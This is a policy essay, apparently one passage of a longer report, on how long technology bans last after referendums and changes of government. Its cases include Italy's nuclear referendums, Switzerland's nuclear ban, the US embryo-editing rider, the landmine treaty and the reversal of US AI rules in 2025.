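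Taiwan also has no permanent site for its radioactive waste, and no law on how to choose one for the most dangerous kind. It currently plans to build a repository between 2045 and 2055 (Lin, 2026, *公投過關，核電不會明天發電*). Before the November elections, an environmental group asked 44 candidates for mayor or county magistrate about hosting nuclear facilities. Only 19 replied, and 12 of those, all from the DPP, opposed having a nuclear plant or a final repository in their area.

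Some supporters of a restart think dry storage at the plants is enough for now. They have a point, since forty years of waste already has to be stored somewhere whether or not Maanshan reopens. But another twenty years of operation would add substantially to that waste before anyone has agreed where it should go.

The argument about war is harder to settle because it depends on the kind of attack one expects. A reactor with 18 months of fuel would be valuable in a blockade but could become a liability in a bombardment, because an enemy could threaten a meltdown by cutting the power lines or cooling it depends on. Chao and colleagues cite Russia's use of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine and would rather spend the money on renewables, batteries and local grids that are harder to disable.

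After the vote, the cabinet repeated that a restart would need assured safety, a solution for the waste and social consensus, but it has not defined any of these conditions precisely. The polls Chao and colleagues describe could support either side on consensus. About 60% of people want a larger share of nuclear power, but more than 60% consider it dangerous, and more than 60% would not accept a plant in their own neighbourhood. A government that no longer wanted to restart Maanshan could cite any of the conditions as unmet. It would not have to pass a new ban, because the reactors stay shut without a new licence.

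## How long does a referendum bind a country?

In Italy, a referendum binds parliament for roughly one parliamentary term, and during that time it only stops parliament from restoring what voters repealed. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, and after each vote a later parliament passed a law to bring it back. The phase-out has still held in practice, because the first of those laws never led to a reactor and the second, passed in September 2026, does not yet authorise one.

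### What the 1987 questions asked

Article 75 of the Italian constitution lets 500,000 voters call a referendum to repeal all or part of a law. More than half of the electorate must take part for the result to count. Voters can only delete text, so campaigners who want to stop something have to find provisions whose removal would hinder it.

After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, anti-nuclear campaigners in Italy sought to repeal three legal provisions by referendum. The first let a committee of ministers choose the site for a nuclear plant if the regions missed the deadline. The second paid municipalities that hosted nuclear or coal plants. The third let Enel, the state electricity company, take part in nuclear projects abroad. In November 1987 voters repealed all three, with 80.57%, 79.71% and 71.86% in favour of repeal respectively, on a turnout of about 65%, according to the Interior Ministry's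 Dipartimento per gli Affari interni e territoriali.

The referendum did not close any plants or ban new ones. Enel could have kept its reactors running, and a region that wanted another could still have offered a site. But as *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano* explains, part of the political class and the public interpreted the result as a vote to abandon nuclear power, which pushed the government in that direction. The Socialists, who were in the government, and the opposition Communists had traditionally favoured nuclear power but had already backed the campaign. The Christian Democrats, fearing they would lose votes, told their supporters to follow their consciences (Environment & Society Portal's *Nuclear power no thanks*).

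Italy closed its last two plants, Caorso and Trino Vercellese, in 1990. Both had stopped for refuelling or maintenance before the referendum, so the government only had to leave them switched off.

### A return law, a moratorium and a second vote

Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, wanted nuclear power to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity. According to Baldazzi (2012), *La tormentata vicenda della normativa in materia nucleare*, parliament passed an enabling law in July 2009 that set out principles and left the government to write the detailed rules by decree. The decree followed in February 2010 and created a single procedure for choosing sites and for building and running plants. Opponents then collected signatures for a referendum to repeal these provisions.

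The Fukushima disaster began while the referendum was pending. On 31 March 2011, about a week after the president set the vote for 12 and 13 June, the government issued a decree that removed or changed every provision the campaigners had targeted. The decree imposed a one-year moratorium instead, so that Italy could gather "further scientific evidence" on safety. Parliament dropped the one-year limit when it confirmed the decree in May.

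Repealing a law normally cancels a referendum on it. But under a 1978 Constitutional Court ruling, the vote goes ahead on the replacement law if parliament has kept the old law's principles. Berlusconi and his allies made it easier for their opponents to argue that the vote should go ahead by saying publicly that they meant to revive the nuclear programme once the referendum was out of the way. On 3 June, the office of the Court of Cassation that supervises referendums found that the new law, a moratorium, still allowed for nuclear plants, even in the near future, and applied the referendum question to the paragraphs that allowed them. Italians who voted yes ten days later were therefore formally repealing part of the moratorium, because they suspected it would lead back to nuclear power.

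About 94% voted yes. Turnout was about 57% among voters living in Italy and just under 55% including citizens abroad. This was the first Italian referendum in more than 15 years to reach the quorum.

The 94% makes the country look more united than it was, because the quorum gave supporters of nuclear power a good reason to stay at home. Measured as a share of the whole electorate, which is a fairer comparison, yes votes rose from about 46% on the siting question in 1987 to roughly half in 2011.

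### What the Constitutional Court allows

The most important ruling on how long such a vote binds parliament concerned a different question on the same ballot in June 2011. Voters repealed a law that restricted local authorities' freedom to give public services, such as water and transport, to companies they owned. In August the government issued a decree with much the same rules, some copied word for word, although it left out water. Several regions sued.

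In July 2012 the court annulled the new rules. The reasoning in Corte costituzionale's *Sentenza 199/2012* (2012) has two steps:

1. **Has parliament restored what voters repealed?** It has if the new law keeps both the guiding principles and the essential content of the old one, whatever its title. Parliament otherwise remains free to legislate on the subject.
2. **Has anything changed since the vote?** Parliament may restore the old rules if a change in the "political framework" or in the "factual circumstances" justifies it.

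The government had waited 23 days after the official publication of the result, and the court found that nothing relevant had changed in that time.

The court did not define either kind of change. Ferri, in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*, reasons that a new government cannot be enough, because the court annulled the rules even though Berlusconi had lost office in November 2011 and the next government had tightened them further. Ferri thinks the most convincing reading is that voters must first elect a new parliament. New facts could release parliament sooner, and Ferri's examples include unforeseeable economic changes and scientific or technological discoveries. Justin Frosini, a professor of public law at Bocconi University, also puts the limit at one parliamentary term, or five years at most (Rinaldi, 2025, *Past referendums won't block Italy’s nuclear push, but politics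 could*).

Italy held general elections in 2013, 2018 and 2022. On this reading, the 2011 vote stopped binding parliament in 2013, and the 1987 votes had stopped binding it long before Berlusconi's 2009 law. The period is still longer than the two years that Taiwan's government must respect a policy referendum.

The protection is also weaker than it seems, because someone with the right to sue has to enforce it. In April 1993, during a major corruption scandal, 90.3% of voters chose to abolish public funding for political parties. Parliament then brought the money back under other names. One law paid parties "reimbursements" for election campaigns, according to ACE Project, an encyclopaedia of elections. Another, in January 1997, gave them a share of income tax revenue.

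The organisers of the 1993 referendum asked the court to strike down the 1997 law. In *Ordinanza 9/1997* (Corte costituzionale, 1997), the court ruled that their special standing had ended with the referendum procedure and that they had no permanent role in overseeing parliament. The court could still review the law if a case reached it another way. In 2012 the regions could challenge the decree because it affected their own powers, but nobody had a comparable claim over party funding.

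A referendum to repeal the reimbursements failed in 2000 because turnout was too low, and they grew to more than €250 million a year (Pacini 2016, *Public funding of political parties in Italy*). Parliament phased out direct funding by 2017, although parties still benefit from tax relief on donations (International IDEA, *Are there provisions for direct public funding to political parties?*). Supporters of the 1993 vote mostly got what they wanted, but an ordinary law passed two decades later did more to achieve it than their 90% majority.

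### The 2026 law

Giorgia Meloni's government has used the same kind of law as Berlusconi's. The Chamber of Deputies passed the new law by 155 votes to 86 on 4 June 2026, and the Senate by 81 to 51 on 23 September. The law gives the government 12 months to issue decrees on building and running plants, handling fuel and waste, and setting up a safety authority. Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega* reports that the government then has another 24 months to correct them.

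The law does not authorise any plant, choose a site or select a type of reactor, as the fact-checking site Pagella Politica points out in *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026). The decrees will set the criteria for all three. The law provides for economic compensation to areas that host plants, which looks a lot like the payments that almost 80% of voters abolished in 1987. If the court's doctrine still protected that result, the compensation provision would be an obvious one to test it on.

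The environment and energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, presents the law as covering a technology voters have not yet judged. "Nuclear power is not a return to the past," he said after the Senate vote, calling it a "new, clean, and sustainable technology" (World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026)). He also told senators that volatile energy markets, geopolitical tensions and climate targets had changed the debate. The government is mainly interested in small modular reactors, which are less powerful than conventional ones. Companies hope to build them largely in factories.

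The government does not need to show that "factual circumstances" have changed, as this argument seems to do, because three elections have already released parliament from the referendum result. The argument matters more for persuading voters. One weakness there is that the 2011 question covered nuclear plants in general, so it is impossible to tell from the result whether people objected to old designs or to the waste, cost and accident risk they associate with any reactor.

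Opponents reply that the new technology is not ready. Greenpeace Italy's director, Giuseppe Onufrio, told Rinaldi that all recent nuclear projects worldwide used conventional reactors and that nuclear power would not lower bills because it costs much more than renewables. After the Senate vote, Greenpeace and three other groups called the law "an empty box full of false promises". The government's own dates give some support to the claim that the technology is not ready. In June 2025, according to the environmental group Legambiente, the government expected the first small reactor by 2031. By September 2026 the minister was forecasting 2033 or 2034, a date the law did not make binding.

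Even the World Nuclear Association's *Italy*, a country profile from the industry's trade body, rates the country's institutions and infrastructure as poorly prepared. Italy has also planned a national repository for its existing nuclear waste for years, but no municipality with a suitable site has agreed to host it.

The government had not issued any decrees by early December 2026. On 2 December, Pichetto told the Chamber that his ministry was finishing the drafts and would start discussing them with other ministries that month (Radiocor's *Nucleare*). The government's power to issue them expires in October 2027, when this parliament's term also ends. If it misses that deadline, the next parliament would have to pass another enabling law, and Italy would still have no procedure for licensing a reactor, so delay favours the phase-out, as with Taiwan's expiring licences.

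No campaign for a third referendum appears to have begun either, perhaps partly because Italian law bars referendum requests in the last year of a parliament's term and in the six months after an election is called. That makes a vote before spring 2028 very unlikely. Frosini expects that a third nuclear referendum would reach the quorum. In an Ipsos survey of November 2024, 81% of Italians opposed nuclear energy. World Nuclear News says that opinion has become more favourable since 2011, but in the 2021 poll it cites, only a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear power.

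### Austria, Sweden and Switzerland

In November 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5%, a margin of about 30,000 votes, not to start up their only nuclear power plant, which had already been built at Zwentendorf. Parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute the following month. A last attempt to lift the ban failed in 1985, a year before Chernobyl, and in 1999 parliament put a ban into a constitutional law, which is still in force.

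Sweden's referendum of March 1980 was advisory, and all three options on the ballot were versions of a nuclear phase-out. The two most popular got about 39% of the vote each. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date but let companies finish the reactors they were building, so the number in operation doubled from six to 12 by 1985. Sweden closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005, by which time it had dropped the 2010 deadline. In 2010, parliament lifted the ban on new reactors.

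Switzerland has a narrower restriction. In May 2017, 58% of voters approved an energy law that bans new nuclear plants but lets existing ones run as long as they are safe. On 19 June 2026 parliament voted to lift the ban. Opponents gathered 78,922 valid signatures against that decision, well over the 50,000 needed, so the decision will go to a popular vote on 28 February 2027 at the earliest (Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull’energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026)).

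The Swiss opponents include the Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and part of the Centre party. They say that parliament is ignoring three popular votes for a renewable future, in 2017, 2023 and 2024, but only the 2017 vote was on a law containing the ban. They also argue that new plants would cost billions and make the country dependent on imported uranium, some of it Russian. Corriere del Ticino reported that, when they launched their campaign in June, they also said new plants would slow the growth of renewables.

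### Margin, legal form or reactors?

| Vote | Support for the restriction | Legal result | Reactors at the time | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria 1978 | 50.5% | Statute, then constitutional law | One finished, none running | Still in force after 48 years |
| Sweden 1980 | All options included a phase-out | Advisory vote, then a decision by parliament | Six running, six more to come | Ban on new reactors lifted after 30 years |
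| Italy 1987 | 72% to 81% | Three provisions repealed, no ban | Plants idle or about to close | Return law after 22 years |
| Italy 2011 | 94% | Return law repealed, no ban | None | New enabling law after 15 years |
| Switzerland 2017 | 58% | Statute | Five running | Parliament voted to lift the ban after 9 years; popular vote pending |

The margin of victory explains the least about how long a result lasts. The closest vote has lasted longest, and parliament reversed the most lopsided one after 15 years. This fits the study of American state referendums, in which most measures that had barely passed were still law decades later. Five votes in four countries can't rule out a small effect, especially since the Italian margins partly reflect who stayed home, but there is little reason to expect a landslide alone to protect a restriction.

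Legal form seems to matter, but constitutional law cannot explain how Austria's ban survived its first 21 years, when it was an ordinary statute. Parliament could probably make the ban constitutional law because hardly anyone still wanted to lift it. Its constitutional form would matter more if a future majority wanted to lift the ban, because repeal would need two-thirds of the lower house.

Switzerland and Italy offer a better comparison. In both countries, about 1% of the electorate can force a vote on a new law. But the Swiss vote comes before the law takes effect and has no quorum, so a parliament that wants to undo a popular restriction has to persuade a majority of those who vote. In Italy the law takes effect first, and its opponents then need half the electorate to vote. It is therefore considerably harder for the Swiss parliament to remove a voter-approved restriction on its own,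 while the Italian system mainly protects parliament's most recent decision.

Whether a country has an operating nuclear industry helps explain whether it keeps or builds reactors after a referendum. When Sweden voted for a phase-out, it had six reactors running and six more on the way. Each closure would have meant giving up a working plant, and most of the plants outlasted the policy. Austria and Italy had no operating plants to protect after 1990. Two Italian governments still passed laws to bring back nuclear power, because passing a law costs little compared with building a reactor. But every project had to start without a site, a licensing system or a company already running a plant, so a hostile vote could end the effort before construction began, as happened in 2011, less than two years after the enabling law passed.

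Austria may also have kept its ban because it needed nuclear power less than Italy did. Austria gets more than half of its electricity from hydropower, while Italy depends heavily on imported gas and so had more to gain from lifting its ban. Because Austria has the hydropower, the idle plant and the constitutional clause, it is impossible to tell from its record how much each one mattered.

The Swiss vote in 2027 should provide more evidence on how a ban's legal form affects its survival. Parliament has already decided to lift the ban, so if voters reject the change, the ban will have survived only because they could overrule parliament. If they accept it, the 2017 vote will have bound the country for about ten years, and Switzerland will still need a company willing to build a plant.

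## Which other technology bans have lasted, and which were undone?

Of seven well-known restrictions on other technologies, three seem to be holding: the American bar on starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, the American moratorium on nuclear test explosions, and England's moratorium on fracking (breaking rock underground with high-pressure fluid to release gas). New Zealand has repealed its ban on offshore oil and gas exploration, and Belgium has repealed its nuclear phase-out. Five countries have left the treaty against landmines, and the US government is replacing its ban on supersonic flight over land.

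Elections explain less than one might expect about which bans lasted. In the table, a change of governing party means that the president's or prime minister's party changed.

| Restriction | Instrument | Who lost by it | Party changes survived | What led to the reversal or challenge | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on civil supersonic flight over land, 1973 | Agency rule | Airlines and makers of supersonic aircraft | Seven; the eighth brought an order to repeal it | New aircraft companies, quieter ways of flying | Replacement proposed in July 2026 |
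| US rider on editing embryos for birth, 2015 | Condition in a yearly spending law | Some families with genetic diseases; a few start-ups | Three | A subcommittee dropped it in 2019 | Renewed every year so far |
| US nuclear test moratorium, 1992 | Statute, then presidential policy | Weapons designers | Six | President's statement of October 2025 | Energy secretary said in November 2025 that no nuclear explosions were planned |
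| New Zealand's offshore exploration ban, 2018 | Statute | Oil and gas companies | None | Election of 2023, worries about gas supply | Repealed in July 2025 |
| England's fracking moratorium, 2019 | Ministerial policy | Shale gas companies | One | Gas crisis and a new prime minister in 2022 | Restored after five weeks |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Treaty | Armies | At least two in each country that left | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | Five countries out, about 160 still in |
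| Belgium's nuclear phase-out, 2003 | Statute | Engie, the reactors' main owner | Four, with amendments | Gas crisis of 2022, new coalition in 2025 | Repealed in May 2025 |

### A speed limit with hardly any traffic

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land in 1973 to protect people from sonic booms. The rule changed little in the next half-century, according to *FAA Releases Proposed Rule to Enable Supersonic Flight Over Land*, a notice from the American Association of Airport Executives. For most of that time, few companies had reason to fight it, because Congress had stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and the British-French Concorde could reach New York over the sea.

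The rule also exempted flights with special permission, and in 2021 the FAA updated the procedure for granting it. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up, used this exemption to fly a test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025. The exemption therefore helped create the industry that now opposes the ban.

That June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days. The agency took more than a year to publish a proposal. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, the FAA called the ban "outdated" and cited new flying techniques and more commercial interest. Public comments were due by 17 August 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes that Congress was considering a bill on the same subject.

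DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026) describes an interim rule that would replace the speed limit with a noise standard, so "repeal" is a slightly misleading word for the proposal. The extra air pressure from a boom could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot at the ground, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Concorde's boom measured nearly 2 pounds per square foot, so the rule would still keep Concorde off overland routes. The 1973 rule restricted speed because speed was a good proxy for noise. If aircraft can now fly fast without an audible boom, the FAA can drop the speed limit and keep most of the protection against noise.

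### Nuclear tests and three energy bans

The US moratorium on nuclear testing has outlasted the law behind it. In 1992 Congress halted tests for nine months, allowed a few more until 1996, and banned them after that unless another country tested. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which ended the statutory ban. In 1999 the Senate refused to ratify a treaty banning all nuclear tests. Every president from Bill Clinton to Joe Biden kept to the moratorium anyway. On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, but three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests under discussion would not involve nuclear explosions.

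New Zealand's ban is the clearest case of an election ending a restriction. A Labour-led coalition stopped issuing new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration in 2018, and a National-led coalition repealed the ban in July 2025 by 68 votes to 54. The small New Zealand First party belonged to both coalitions. The new government also set aside NZ$200 million to buy stakes in gas fields, partly because companies feared Labour would return to power and restore the ban.

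In England, a Conservative government imposed a moratorium on fracking in November 2019 after drilling in Lancashire caused earth tremors. Conservative prime minister Liz Truss lifted it in September 2022, during the gas crisis. Her Conservative successor, Rishi Sunak, restored it five weeks later, with no general election in between. The moratorium survived Labour's victory in 2024, which is unsurprising because Labour wanted a permanent ban.

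Belgium's 2003 law limited each of its seven reactors to 40 years of operation and banned new ones. Later parliaments extended the lives of the three oldest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a coalition that included the Greens agreed to keep the two newest running for ten more years, so most of the weakening of the phase-out happened before the government that formally repealed it took office. The Chamber of Representatives voted 102 to 8 for repeal in May 2025, but two more reactors still closed that autumn. As in Taiwan after 2018, repealing the law did not give old reactors permission to run or owners who wanted to run them.

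### The embryo rule that Congress renews every year

In June 2015, two months after Chinese scientists reported editing human embryos in a laboratory, the US House of Representatives took up a spending bill with a rider, a clause attached to a bill about something else. The rider would stop the Food and Drug Administration, which has to clear clinical trials, from spending money to evaluate such work (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). President Obama signed the final version of the bill that December.

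The rider blocks the permission that a company needs before it can try to produce a baby from an edited embryo. It does not ban the editing itself, and privately funded laboratory research remains legal. Normally an American drug trial may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. If the rider only stopped officials from reviewing applications, a trial might therefore go ahead without review. The current text, in the Congressional Record (2025), avoids this by forbidding officials to acknowledge an application, which "shall be deemed to have not been received".

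*The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (Cohen and Adashi, 2016) pointed out that the first rider would expire when the fiscal year ended in September 2016 unless Congress renewed it. Congress has renewed it every year since, under Obama, Trump, Biden and Trump again.

The rider came closest to lapsing in 2019, after Democrats won control of the House. On 23 May a subcommittee approved a draft of the spending bill without it. The scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists who had challenged the rider mostly wanted to allow mitochondrial replacement, a different procedure that it also blocks. In this procedure, doctors move the nucleus of an egg with defective mitochondria (structures that supply a cell with energy) into an egg with healthy ones. Mitochondria carry a little DNA of their own, so the child inherits genes from three people.

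Twelve days later, the full committee put the rider back by a voice vote. Supporters cited the case of the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who had announced the first gene-edited babies six months before. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* reports that the committee's Democratic chair, Nita Lowey, "reluctantly supported" the change. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Democrat who carries a mutation that raises the risk of cancer, voted against it, hoping that research might one day remove the mutation from her family. The rider had broader support than the spending bill that contained it, which the committee then approved by 29 votes to 21 along party lines, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019).

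Several Democrats objected more to the method than to the ban. Sanford Bishop, who had removed the rider while chairing the subcommittee, accepted it as a safeguard until the health policy committees could deal with the question. Seven years later, Congress still relies on the rider. Even a campaign group that wants to keep it described burying riders in budget bills as "a terrible way to approach policy making" (Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*).

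This rider is easier to keep than to remove, even though it lapses unless the House, the Senate and the president all act. They have to pass a spending bill anyway, and they usually start from the previous year's text. Anyone who wants to end the rider must take it out and defend that choice in public, and a president who disliked it would have to veto the entire bill.

An older rider suggests that this pattern is general. Since 1996 the Dickey-Wicker Amendment has barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) counts 22 stem-cell measures passed between 1998 and 2015, 15 of them spending provisions that carried this amendment. By contrast, the limits on stem-cell research that President George W. Bush imposed by executive action lasted only until Obama revoked them in 2009. The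 paper calls such riders "sticky" and suggests that the embryo-editing ban might be here to stay, and the ban has remained in place for the nine years since.

Until recently, though, nobody had a business plan that depended on ending the ban on gene-edited babies. By 2025 three start-ups were considering editing embryos for use in pregnancies, according to Undark (2026). One, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started another, Origin Genomics. The new company hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease genes outweigh the risks (Stein 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for fertility treatment could lead to a change (*The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot*).

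Some prominent Republicans still oppose embryo editing. In December 2025 Senator John Cornyn wrote to the health secretary about another of the start-ups, Preventive, saying its plans raised "serious ethical and legal questions" (*Sen. Cornyn Letter to HHS on Embryonic Gene Editing*). The House included the rider again in the 2027 spending bill it passed in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The Senate has not yet agreed to that bill, but Congress has passed a stopgap that runs to 11 December 2026 (Smith (2026), *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

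The rider could also become obsolete. It covers research that intentionally creates or modifies an embryo to include a heritable change. In *Gene Editing Sperm and Eggs (not Embryos)*, Cohen, Sherkow and Adashi ask whether the law treats editing the sperm or egg before fertilization differently. The word "creates" probably covers an embryo made from an edited egg, but a company with enough at stake might want a court to decide.

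### Leaving the landmine treaty

Unlike the embryo rider, the Mine Ban Treaty is binding international law with no expiry date, and the campaign behind it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. Members may not make, use, store or transfer anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but most of Russia's western neighbours did. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) gives the dates: Lithuania in 2003, Estonia in 2004, Latvia and Ukraine in 2005, then Finland and Poland from 2012.

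On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel landmines. They said that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased" (Liang, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*, 2025) and that the security situation "has fundamentally deteriorated" since they joined (Semafor, *Poland and Baltic nations to quit landmine treaty over Russia threat*, 2025). They were asking for the option to use mines more than announcing a plan to lay them, and wrote that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025).

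None of these countries needed a change of government to withdraw. Parliament approved withdrawal by 81 to 1 in Estonia, 157 to 18 in Finland and 413 to 15 in Poland's lower house. Donald Tusk was Poland's prime minister both when it ratified the treaty in 2012 and when it left. Earlier sections treated elections as the main danger to a restriction, but Poland withdrew under the same leader because circumstances had changed.

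The Mine Ban Treaty requires six months' notice to withdraw. The Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), and their withdrawals took effect on 27 December. Ukrinform's *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty* dates Finland's exit to 10 January 2026, and Poland's took effect on 20 February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

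A country that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound by the treaty until the war is over. This rule is meant to prevent withdrawal when countries are most tempted to leave, but it probably made early exit more attractive, since a government that waited until it was invaded could no longer leave during the war. Ukraine was already at war and could not leave this way, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

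Destroying equipment did little to protect the mine ban. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015, but mines are cheap and simple to make, so a government can replace them far more easily than a demolished reactor.

Human Rights Watch argues that the withdrawals put civilians at unnecessary risk. MAG, a mine-clearing charity, also regretted them but acknowledged that Russia's neighbours have legitimate fears. The treaty never covered anti-vehicle mines, so these armies could already lawfully mine a road or field against tanks. But it left them no equivalent against soldiers on foot, and the war in Ukraine had persuaded their governments that this mattered. Norway, which also has a land border with Russia, decided to stay in the treaty despite the same war, so the threat was a strong reason to leave but did not make leaving inevitable.

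### Cost, industry, morality and rivals

A restriction that requires little sacrifice should be easier to keep. For decades the supersonic ban cost airlines almost nothing, and American weapons laboratories learned to check their warheads with computers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. But New Zealand's ban also required little sacrifice at first, since companies kept their existing permits, and it did not survive its first change of governing party. The sacrifice can also grow while the rule stays the same. Finland's obligations under the landmine treaty were the same in 2025 as in 2012, but its estimate of what it might need in a war had changed.

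Bans also seem more likely to last when no organised industry opposes them. The supersonic ban came under serious pressure once new companies wanted to sell aircraft, and embryo editing may be entering the same stage. England's fracking moratorium is an exception. Shale companies had already drilled wells and lobbied against it, but they faced organised opponents near the drilling sites, including Conservative members of parliament who feared for their seats. The landmine treaty is also an exception, because the governments that left it wanted the weapon themselves and no mine industry led the campaign to leave.

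Moral objections held by both parties have helped the embryo rider survive, as the 2019 vote showed. The landmine treaty had at least as much moral support when these countries joined, but that did not keep them in it. The supersonic ban lasted 53 years though it had hardly any moral content. Perhaps a moral objection protects a ban best when breaking the ban offers no urgent advantage. If so, it is hard to say how much the objection itself helps the ban last.

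Rivals' actions matter most for bans on weapons. Russia never accepted the landmine treaty and used mines heavily in Ukraine, so the treaty bound its neighbours but not their likely enemy. The same worry can arise in medicine. Peter Marks, then a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration, said that the United States might have to reconsider its embryo ban if other countries allowed the practice (Citeline's *Heritable Genetic Modification Debate May Ignite Again As Technology Advances*). Yet American presidents did not resume nuclear tests when India and Pakistan tested in 1998, or when North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017. Those countries were not America's main nuclear rivals. The United States had also carried out about half of all nuclear tests, so a worldwide halt preserved its lead in knowledge.

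The earlier repeal condition, G > F + R, fits these cases better than any single pattern. Most of the restrictions lasted while the gain from lifting them (G) was small, and were challenged when a war, a fuel shortage or a new industry raised it. Fracking in 2022 is the hardest case to explain. High gas prices made the gain look large, but the fight inside the governing party (F) was damaging, and geologists doubted that English shale would yield much gas soon. This account is close to circular, because it is easy to decide after a repeal that the gain must have been large. A proper test would measure the gain beforehand.

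### The bans that nobody remembers

In 2025 governments repealed, withdrew from or ordered the repeal of four of these seven restrictions, but this doesn't show that most technology bans fail, because people remember the bans that somebody fights over. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 80 uncontroversial bans, of which governments end 10%, and 20 controversial ones, of which they end half. Governments have then ended 18 of the 100. If later writers remember every controversial ban but only one in ten of the others, they will recall about 28 bans, of which about 11 ended. The failure rate will appear to be 39% instead of 18%.

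This comparison also leaves out technologies that disappeared, or never arrived, without a ban. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the law and governance of AI, has collected dozens of possible examples. Most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that governments considered or started ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Other possible examples are nuclear-powered aircraft, which engineers worked on, and a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

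Maas argues that this history makes people too pessimistic about restraint, because weapons that were built are remembered better than weapons that were not. When a government does drop a technology, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked, even if officials at the time expected it to work and worried about its risks. Maas concludes only that restraint is more common than most people think, not that it is easy or wise in any particular case.

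The examples are uneven evidence that restrictions last. Many governments gave up a technology because it was too expensive or because departments fought each other, and a project cancelled for lack of money doesn't show whether a later government would hold back from a technology it wanted. Maas accepts that the reasons are often hard to separate and that many of the cases need further study.

A list of federal bans would leave out human cloning, even though the restraint on it has lasted longer than several of the bans in the table. After the birth of Dolly the sheep became public in 1997, members of Congress introduced several bills to outlaw cloning people. None became law, but no cloning industry followed. Spivak and colleagues conclude that market forces created "a de facto ban". They may overstate the market's role, because by their own count as many as 17 states had banned cloning,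 and the Dickey-Wicker Amendment kept federal money away from the research.

The opposite mistake is to credit a law with restraint that would have happened anyway. For most of the time it was in force, the supersonic ban prohibited flights that few companies could have operated at a profit. Those decades count fully toward the ban's duration, but they are weak evidence of how it would have fared against determined opponents.

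Maas also identifies conditions that made restraint easier in the past, including a long and uncertain path to a working product with nothing profitable to sell along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. Maas finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI. The first is missing because AI companies already sell each generation of models while they develop the next.

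## What has happened to government rules on AI when power changed hands?

The United States has changed presidents once since governments began writing rules for frontier models. Within four months, the new administration had cancelled or disowned the two best-known rules that rested on the previous administration's authority. Laws passed by legislatures have done better so far, but of the four most prominent, only California's took effect unamended and on its original date. New York softened its law, the European Union postponed part of its own, and Colorado replaced its law before it applied.

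### Biden's order of 2023

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It mainly required companies to give the government information. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to report its plans, its protections against theft of the model, and its safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

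The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It had lasted just under 15 months. Trump left the Defense Production Act in place but stopped using it to require reports from AI developers. The Commerce Department had proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished it, so the new administration had no agency rule to repeal, which would have been a slower process.

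Some of the order's effects outlasted it. The White House (2024) reported in July that agencies had completed every task due within 270 days, and revoking an order doesn't undo finished work. The new administration also kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up at about the same time as the order, and renamed it CAISI in June 2025.

Biden left in place two AI orders from Trump's first term, one on research and one on federal agencies' own use of AI. Neither imposed duties on companies. Whether an order survives probably depends more on partisan disagreement over it than on its legal form.

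### Chip exports, reversed twice

Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Framework on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The framework capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy and restricted exports of the most capable closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it.

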